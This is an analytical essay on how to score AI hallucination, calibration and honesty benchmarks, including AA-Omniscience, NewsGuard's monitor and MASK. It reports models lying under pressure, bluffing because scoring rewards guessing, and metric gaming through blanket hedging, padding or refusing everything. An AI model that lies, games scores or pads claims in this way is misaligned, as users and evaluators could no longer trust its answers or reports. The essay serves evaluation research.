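The AA-Omniscience test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson and colleagues allow a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. With N questions in total, their main measures are:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ N

Accuracy = correct ÷ N

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (N − correct)

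The test asks for just the answer, which leaves little room for hedging. If a model hedges anyway and says it doesn't know, the grader marks the response "not attempted", even if the model goes on to suggest answers. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it is not aware who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the model gets no credit for naming him. Under the same rule, a model could suggest two wrong names without a penalty, and a user might believe one of them.

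The hallucination rate is easy to misunderstand because it leaves out every question the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those 12% are divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right. Nearly seven in eight of the answers it gave were right, but a reader could take the 57% to mean that most were false.

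The hallucination rate also depends heavily on how the grader treats hedges. If hedged answers count as attempts, the rate is 73% (27 ÷ 37) for Model A and 85% (29 ÷ 34) for Model B. If they count as not attempted, it falls to 23% (12 ÷ 52) for Model A but only to 73% (27 ÷ 37) for Model B.

Several recent results closely resemble the two-model example. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 4 Argon with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compared Gemini 4 Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5 in October. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published rates.

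| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | 50% | about 8% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 63% | about 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | 58% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 13 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but their net scores were nearly the same. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, Argon would lead on net score by about 28 to 6. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had higher accuracy than Gemini 4 Carbon but a lower net score.

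The September and October rows used different questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the October revision removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others. Gemini 4 Argon's reported hallucination rate was 15% on the September version and 4% on the October version, so an auditor shouldn't treat the difference as a trend.

Different rules have often produced different leaders, as the current leaderboard and two earlier versions credited to Jackson and colleagues show.

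| Leaderboard | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 (17%) |
| Later, before the October revision | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| Current | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium setting (4%) |

A rate of 1% means that MiniCPM5-1B declined, or answered only partially, 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Such a low rate is good, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model answered correctly.

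Artificial Analysis combines these figures in more than one way. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index of model ability that gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. On the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of those 15 points and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10.1, even though Fable leads by 13 points on net score.

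### When another model answers the refusals

A model can refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because its developer has told it not to discuss the subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some refused requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if the customer allows it. The testing company Vals AI allowed this in its tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as failures instead lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

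The difference means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to almost 38% of the science questions. An audit of the service should count these answers because the customer received them. An audit of Fable 5's own knowledge should leave them out, and it shouldn't treat the refusals as gaps in that knowledge. The fairest figure for that purpose is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, reported with the share of questions it answered. The current AA-Omniscience leaderboard also lists Fable 5.2 with "Default Fallback", so the same question arises there.

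### False claims repeated with a caveat

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* treats hedges more strictly than either of these tests. It sorts replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. A reply counts as misinformation if it repeats the false claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". If a chatbot writes, "Reports say the mayor sold Kellbrook Bridge, but treat them with care," and the story is false, the reply counts as misinformation.

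The main argument for counting hedged repetitions as false claims is that NewsGuard tests only claims it considers provably false. A chatbot that could have found the refutation but only urged caution leaves the user with the story and no reason to reject it. However, readers discount hedged claims somewhat, and the resulting rate doesn't show how many replies contained a warning. Suppose a chatbot receives NewsGuard's usual 30 prompts, debunks 15 claims, declines to judge five, repeats four without a caveat and repeats six with one. Its false-claim rate is 33% by NewsGuard's rule and 13% if only repetitions without a caveat count. An auditor could keep the rule and publish both figures.

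Non-responses matter as much to NewsGuard's trend, because they fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. All other replies were either false claims or debunks.

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims ÷ all replies | 18% | 35% |
| False claims ÷ replies that took a side | 26% | 35% |
| Debunks ÷ all replies | 51% | 65% |
| Debunks minus false claims | 33 points | 30 points |

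The false-claim rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only about a third among replies that took a side. The debunk rate also rose, and the gap between the two rates hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that chatbots stopped declining to answer, and slightly more of the extra answers were wrong than right. These figures are more than a year old, so they don't show how current chatbots behave.

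The false-claim rate is a better guide to harm than a rate that also counts non-responses, because a reader who gets no answer is usually better off than one who gets a false answer. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes non-responses as a way for developers to "avoid the problem", which is a fair criticism when the reader wanted the news explained.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

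*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that scoring rules help explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability q of being right then earns q points on average by answering and zero by declining, so it should always guess. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

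"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, although its rubric might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. The paper argues that developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to bluff as students do. When a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, guessing can only raise a model's expected score. How much this explains the behavior of actual models is less certain, because that depends on how closely developers train for these scores, which the paper doesn't measure.

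The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worth more than declining when

q − (1 − q)k > 0, which means q > k ÷ (1 + k)

To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the auditor sets k ÷ (1 + k) equal to t. Solving for k gives the penalty:

k = t ÷ (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 and should say "I don't know". (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

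The next table applies the penalty to Models A and B, in points per 100 questions. It assumes that they would give the same answers whatever the penalty.

| Threshold | Penalty | Hedged answers ignored: A | Hedged answers ignored: B | Hedged answers scored: A | Hedged answers scored: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 63 | 63 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | −18 | −18 | −21 |
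| 0.9 | 9 | −60 | −180 | −180 | −195 |

At a threshold of 0.75, Model A is 30 points ahead if the auditor ignores hedged answers but only 3 ahead if she scores them like plain ones. She therefore still needs a rule for hedged answers, even with the penalty. The paper acknowledges that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every response.

The paper also recommends stating the threshold in every question, because a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty it hasn't been given. The auditor can then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as the penalty rises. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but the paper considers this impractical because that harm varies with the problem and the user.

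Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers, and Wei and colleagues suggested doing the same for SimpleQA in 2024. Jackson and colleagues cite both precedents and deduct one point per error, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. But they tell models only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, without stating the size of the penalty. A cautious model might answer only when it is at least 90% confident, and lose points by declining questions it had a 70% chance of getting right. Jackson and colleagues also consider deducting half a point, which would lower the threshold to one-third.

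Adoption since then has been partial. The hallucination rate makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's overall index, and most of the rest depends on completing tasks or getting answers right. Another Artificial Analysis index includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for declining to answer.

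### Hedging everything and padding the record

A developer can game each rule deliberately, or training can happen to push a model that way. If hedged answers don't count, a model can improve its hit rate by hedging almost everything. Suppose Model B gives the same 95 answers as before but puts "I think" in front of all but its ten most confident ones, and nine of those ten are right. Its hit rate on plain answers rises from 70% to 90%, even though its 95 answers are no more accurate overall.

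The rest of the data makes the change obvious. Coverage by plain answers falls from 90% to 10%, while the number of right answers stays at 66. The hedges also become less useful, because 57 of the 85 hedged answers (67%) are right and a hedge no longer shows readers which answers to doubt. The model did need some ability to identify the answers likely to be right, since hedging at random would have left its hit rate at about 70%. An auditor can credit that ability and still object that the model gave readers so little information.

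Reporting coverage beside the hit rate exposes this tactic. Comparing models at equal coverage also guards against it, as with the 90 answers on which Models A and B each got 63 right. A penalty rule can be gamed too, because refusing everything earns exactly zero. In the original AA-Omniscience results, a zero would have placed fourth of 36, since only three models scored above zero. No model came close to refusing everything, and with the best net score now at 67, doing so would no longer be worthwhile. Evasion can also be safe in lie tests, where it usually doesn't count as a lie.

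Padding raises the hit rate by adding firm claims rather than avoiding them, so coverage doesn't expose it. Suppose Model B adds two obvious facts to each of its 90 plain answers, such as that a bridge has two ends. An auditor who scores every claim now counts 270, of which 243 are true, so the hit rate rises from 70% to 90% again, and coverage looks excellent.

A model may be padding its answers with obvious truths if the number of claims per answer jumps, here from one to three, while the number of false claims doesn't fall. Model B still makes 27 false claims per 100 questions. Publishing the number of false claims per 100 questions is probably the simplest defence, because padding doesn't lower it. The auditor can also score only the claim that answers the question, as Haas and colleagues instruct their grader to do, or report hard and easy claims separately.

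Near-duplicate questions can distort a test's scores. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model with one good source on the subject could gain more than a hundred points. They removed near-duplicates and, where they had a choice, kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Choosing questions this way makes a test harder but can bias it against the models used to choose them. This may partly explain why GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly worse on the revised set than on the original.

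A chatbot could also game NewsGuard's test by denying every claim, which would earn a perfect score because all the claims are false. Mixing in some true but surprising claims would catch this.

An auditor can publish the counts behind her score, whichever scoring rule she prefers. For Model A, these are 48 right and 12 wrong plain answers, 15 right and 15 wrong hedged answers, and 10 refusals. A reader who thinks an error should lose three points, or that answers hedged with "I think" should count in full, can then recalculate the score.

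## Calibration when the set of counted claims changes

The counts for Model A are enough to calculate its hit rate under any rule, but calibration error and the Brier score also require a probability for every answer. The auditor therefore has to decide which answers to include and what probability each kind of wording stands for. Her choices can improve one of these two scores while worsening the other.

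Model A gave 60 plain answers, of which 80% were right, and 30 hedged answers, of which 50% were right. Suppose a group of readers has rated the wording and put plain answers at 95% and hedged ones at 60%. The gap between confidence and hit rate is then 15 points for plain answers and 10 points for hedged ones, and calibration error is the weighted average:

(60 × 0.15 + 30 × 0.10) ÷ 90 = 0.133

The Brier score for the same 90 answers is 0.208. If the auditor decides that hedged answers are not committed claims and drops them, calibration error worsens to 0.15 but the Brier score improves to 0.183.

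The reason is that the Brier score also depends on how unpredictable the answers are. The formula for the rain forecaster's expected score also fits a group of answers that share one confidence p, if h is the share that are right:

Brier score = (p − h)² + h(1 − h)

The squared term is the calibration gap. The other term depends only on the hit rate and peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

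| Group | Read as | Right | Squared gap | h(1 − h) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Hedged | 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Dropping Model A's hedged answers changes its scores without making the model better or worse. The average gap rises because the hedged answers had the smaller gap. The Brier score falls because those answers were no better than coin flips, which score 0.25 each even when the stated probability is 50%.

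### Changing only the reading of the hedge

The auditor can also keep all 90 answers and change only the number she gives to a hedge.

| Treatment of hedged answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Read as 50% | 0.100 | 0.205 |
| Read as 60% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Read as 75% | 0.183 | 0.226 |
| Dropped | 0.150 | 0.183 |

If she reads hedges as 50%, dropping the hedged answers raises calibration error by half. If she reads them as 75%, Sherman Kent's figure for "probable", dropping them lowers it. At 65%, dropping them makes no difference, because the hedged answers have the same 15-point gap as the plain ones. She can't tell whether dropping them will raise or lower calibration error until she decides what probability the hedges express.

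Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Tao and colleagues think that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". For Model A, both readings give a calibration error of 0.167, but its hedged claims look underconfident at 30% and overconfident at 70%.

Chance matters too, because 30 answers is a small sample. A model whose hedged answers are right 60% of the time in the long run would get 15 or fewer right out of 30 about one time in six. The gap for plain answers is much harder to explain by chance.

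Refusals raise a similar problem. If the auditor enters Model A's ten refusals as answers with 0% confidence, none of them right, each has a gap of zero between confidence and outcome. Calibration error then falls to 0.12 and the Brier score to 0.188. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on both, so refusals don't belong in either measure.

Tao and colleagues leave refusals out of calibration error but count them as zero confidence when computing AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Model A's AUROC is 0.66 without the refusals and 0.75 with them. If the auditor drops both the hedged answers and the refusals, every remaining answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

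AUROC has an advantage for hedged text because it only requires that a hedge mean less confidence than a plain answer, whether that is 50% or 75%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUROC, however. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by refusing to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

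### Do unprompted hedges mark errors?

Model A's hedges are informative because its hedged answers are wrong 50% of the time and its plain answers only 20%. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative real models' hedges are when nobody asks them to hedge. The researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each question had a clear version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

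When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The wording gave users little warning, since 75.3% of wrong answers across both versions carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The AUROC was 0.56.

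The published rates imply that about 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers were hedged. Excluding them would raise the hit rate from about 56% to 60% and lower coverage from 82% to 68%. It would remove about 130 errors and leave about 390. If unhedged answers are read as 95% confident and hedged ones as 60%, as they were for Model A, the exclusion would raise calibration error from 0.33 to 0.35 and the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.36. Both scores get worse because the unhedged answers were wrong so often that they scored worse than the hedged ones.

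The 75.3% figure depends on how Sadi and colleagues sorted wording into hedged, qualified and assertive. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in the qualified group, along with plain statements. Some of the "unhedged" errors therefore contained words that many readers would take as a warning. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used wording as strong as "definitely".

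The two coders agreed poorly on this wording at first (kappa 0.50), but they agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. They had also agreed closely on correctness, but both had mistakenly marked many requests for the missing detail as wrong answers. A later check reclassified 247 replies as non-answers. If all 247 had been counted as errors, the overall error rate would have been about 54% instead of 44%.

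Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, which inflated the error rates. The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The five models differed too, with Gemma 4 leaving 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 82.5%, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one system, especially to proprietary models, which the study didn't include.

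### Comparing the wording with the model's own uncertainty

A hedge on a right answer may look like needless caution in these figures, even if the model was unsure. To judge whether the wording was honest, an auditor has to compare it with the model's uncertainty, not with whether the answer was right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score for this, called faithfulness, in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

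They estimate two numbers for each assertion. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of answers that don't contradict the original one. Then:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a chatbot says flatly that the engineer was Ada Whitlock, and 8 of its 20 further answers name somebody else. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the chatbot had said "probably", and readers took that to mean 70%, faithfulness would have been 0.9.

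A plain average of the faithfulness scores would inflate the result for any model that was given easy questions. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which is high when the questions are easy. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers by confidence and give each confidence level equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random.

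With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but their hedges matched their confidence only weakly. The score leaves out questions that a model didn't answer. These made up 1% of the total with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the instruction to hedge, so the scores for the two prompts cover slightly different sets of questions.

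*MetaFaith* applied the measure to 16 models and ten sets of questions. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without any instruction to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several short instructions for each set of questions. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *MetaFaith* also shows that the scores depend heavily on how hedges are judged. The judging method from the 2024 study had a correlation of only 0.21 with a survey of human readings, and a revised method reached 0.67.

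#### Faithful and wrong

A model can do well on this measure and still be wrong. If a chatbot names Whitlock without hedging every time, its faithfulness is 1 whether or not she designed the bridge. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the same measure to score the wording of models' written reasoning, step by step. A small DeepSeek model got 62.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems right, but only 6.3% of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its faithfulness score was 0.79 on both sets when the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible next words.

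Improving one kind of calibration can damage the other. *MetaFaith* tested a prompting method designed to match confidence to accuracy, and GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on one set of questions fell from 0.57 to 0.21. An auditor shouldn't treat a high faithfulness score as evidence of accuracy, or a low calibration error as evidence of honesty.

The measure also depends on a model having a single level of internal confidence. Gani and colleagues estimated that level from word probabilities, from the model's internal states, and from repeated sampling. The DeepSeek model was more faithful than a larger model, QwQ-32B, by the first two estimates but slightly less faithful by repeated sampling. An honesty audit that ranks models by faithfulness should report which estimate it used, and ideally try another.

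#### Could a model have its own code?

A model might use "perhaps" only when it is nearly certain. Readers would misunderstand it, but an auditor who knew how the model used the word could correct for it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such private usages in 13 models. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the models' average internal confidence when they used each hedge on 11 sets of questions.

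The codes were fairly stable within a set of questions but less so between sets. When Liu and Cohan used the average confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges to predict the confidence behind new sentences, the predictions were off by 0.11 in the same set and 0.26 in a different set. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently, but this was partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

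So an auditor who has worked out what a model's "I think" means on history questions can't assume it means the same on medical ones. The results support a simple division between plain and hedged answers more than they support a fine scale of hedges.

### Spontaneous and elicited confidence

Asking a model for a number measures its elicited confidence, but a model that can state its uncertainty on request may still leave it out in ordinary conversation. Tao and colleagues compared elicited confidence with the wording of answers on SimpleQA. They asked the questions normally, then with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and then with a request for a numerical confidence.

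| Model | Measure | Asked normally | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Calibration error | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Calibration error | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | Calibration error | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Claude Sonnet 4's confidence numbers did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its requested hedges were very useful. For GPT-5, the reverse was true. Neither model's hedges could have been predicted from its numbers. GPT-5 mini's unprompted wording looks surprisingly informative, but the AUROC calculation here counts refusals as zero confidence, so refusals may account for much of this result. All three models date from 2025.

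*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared each kind of confidence with accuracy in seven languages, using 23 versions of small and medium-sized open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the models gave to the answer letters had the lowest calibration error, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges that the models were asked to give, and numerical confidence. The models favored multiples of five, and their stated confidence sometimes fell below 25%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

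That order doesn't hold for free text. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options in a smaller test, requested hedges had a slightly lower calibration error than word probabilities (0.49 against 0.54), though both figures are poor.

To show how people perceive the hedges, native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 answers per language might express. Compared with most other groups, Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest expressions lower values. An auditor who applies English speakers' values to a Japanese log could therefore find overconfidence that Japanese users would not perceive.

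#### What the requested number measures

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence a model reports when asked is not mainly an estimate of whether its answer is correct. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". It didn't know about this choice when it rated its confidence.

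Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on two sets of questions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels predicted the later choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Word probabilities did not consistently show this difference. Four reasoning models produced a similar pattern in their stated confidence.

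An innocent explanation is that the model simply withholds every answer below some level of confidence, which would make its ratings predict its choices very well, however accurate they are as estimates of the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that word probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the model's choices but had almost no relation to whether its answers were correct. This makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't completely rule it out, because word probabilities may not capture all the information a model has about its accuracy.

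When an auditor asks a model to rate its confidence in an answer, the rating may be better evidence of how firmly the model will stick to the answer than of whether the answer is correct. The rating also depends on how she asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and replaced "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", and the ratings changed more than when it reworded the original question. The auditor should choose one wording before the audit starts.

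An audit of reliance should score the wording that users saw, because they never saw the requested number. Requested numbers are more useful in an audit of knowledge, where the auditor can check whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments rely most on elicitation. Like Tetlock's study of experts, they require a probability on every question, which avoids the problem of deciding which claims to count. Two of the best known for AI are ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

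AI systems now do very well in both. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

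Even here, the result depends on which bots are counted. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. The top-ten result shows how good AI forecasting can be, while the result for all the bots is closer to what someone would get from the whole field. A statistical tie also doesn't show that the two sides are equal, because the differences between questions were large enough to hide a modest advantage for either.

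When every question requires a number, a forecaster with no idea whether a bill will pass still has to enter something, perhaps 50%, and nobody can distinguish that guess from a careful judgment that the chances are even. The tournament also doesn't record which questions the system would have declined or which predictions it would have volunteered. Many entrants are agents built for forecasting, so their scores may be weak evidence about a chatbot that uses the same model.

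An auditor could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking the chatbot some tournament questions in ordinary language and having readers rate the probability each reply expresses. Suppose a model submits 62% for the bill but tells a user that it will "very likely" pass, which readers take to mean 85%. If the bill fails, the penalty is 0.38 for the number and 0.72 for the words.

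## Honesty tests and what they count as a lie

A model that submits 62% to a tournament but tells a user "very likely" may only be imprecise. To show that it was dishonest, an auditor has to find a statement that contradicts what the model believes. But a reply may contain no clear statement, and the model may have no settled belief.

TruthfulQA, an influential early test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. It scores a model's answers without checking what the model believes. A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a non-committal reply such as "I have no comment" passes. A model that gave this reply every time would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the test also includes a score for how informative the answers are. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first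 did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but that even larger ones later did better. Neither trend shows a change in honesty, because a model that repeats a misconception it believes is mistaken rather than lying.

### How MASK reaches a verdict

Ren and colleagues built MASK to compare what a model states under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally. They wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 private to detect models fitted to the public ones. The procedure has five steps, shown here with an invented case.

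1. The designers write a proposition with a part to fill in, such as "The engineer of Kellbrook Bridge {was/was not} Ada Whitlock". They also write a pressure prompt that makes a false answer useful, such as a rival firm's request for a press release crediting its own founder.
2. They ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions about related details.
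3. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".
4. They give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement.
5. A language model acting as judge decides which version of the proposition each answer supports, and a program compares the two. A statement that differs from the belief is a lie, and one that matches it is honest.

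The judge accepts only definite claims. "All scientific evidence indicates" settles a proposition but "some people say" does not, so a pressured reply that goes no further than that is an evasion. Evasions are not lies, and neither are statements on questions where the model has no stable belief. Both stay in the denominator of the main score:

Honesty score = 1 − (lies ÷ all prompts)

An evasion therefore earns as much credit as an honest answer.

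Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intent to make the listener accept the statement, but they don't check each reply for intent. Instead, they tried to build intent into the prompts by asking for things that could plausibly deceive someone, such as press statements and grant proposals, and by leaving out direct orders to lie. They also avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to contradict it. In one of the six types of scenario, the prompt supplies the facts and the model is asked no neutral questions, so they assume its belief without measuring it.

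The verdicts also contain errors. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 cases by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from the judge's errors, especially if one model's style is harder to classify.

### One set of replies, five rates

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 pressure prompts. In 30 cases its statement contradicts its belief, and in 40 the two match. In 20 cases it has a belief but evades the question, and in the last 10 it has no stable belief.

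| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, out of all prompts | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Lies, out of prompts where it has a stable belief | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| Lies, out of committed statements with a stable belief | 30 ÷ 70 | 43% |
| "Honest", if everything but a lie counts | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| "Honest", if only stating the belief counts | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |

The 30% is how often this kind of pressure produces a lie. The 43% is more relevant to someone who already has a definite statement from the model and knows the model made it under pressure. Calling the model "70% honest" is defensible if honesty only means not lying, but many readers would take it to mean that the model said what it believed 70 times.

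The choice of measure changes how real models rank. The last column of this table is calculated from Ren and colleagues' published rates and excludes evasions and cases without a belief.

| Model | Lied | Stated its belief | Lies ÷ committed statements with a stable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 56% |
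| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied less than any other model in the full results, but it also stated its belief least often. Its beliefs were accurate on only 23% of the examples, and it probably had no stable belief on many of the rest. When it did have one and made a definite statement, it lied about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied twice as often per prompt but had the lowest rate of any model in the last column. (Its 47.6% comes from the full results and is slightly above the 46% ceiling given in the paper's main text.)

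The same problem affects the finding that honesty fell as computing power rose. Small models have fewer stable beliefs, so they have fewer chances to lie. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the correlation was weaker, though still negative. The correlation disappeared under a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. That measure also raises GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0% and Llama 3.2 1B's from 13.1% to 35.8%.

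### Scores from 2026

Some models now score much higher. Anthropic ran MASK for its April 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that card, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines the honesty rate as the share of prompts on which the model did not contradict its own belief, so evasions count as honest. If the April card used the same definition, its 95.4% for Mythos Preview doesn't measure how often the model said what it believed.

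Other papers describe their scores differently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model, Meta's model for programming, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It calls a model honest when its responses under pressure align with its knowledge, which sounds like the stricter rule that gives no credit for evasion. It also reports a "normalized" score for only the cases with an identifiable belief.

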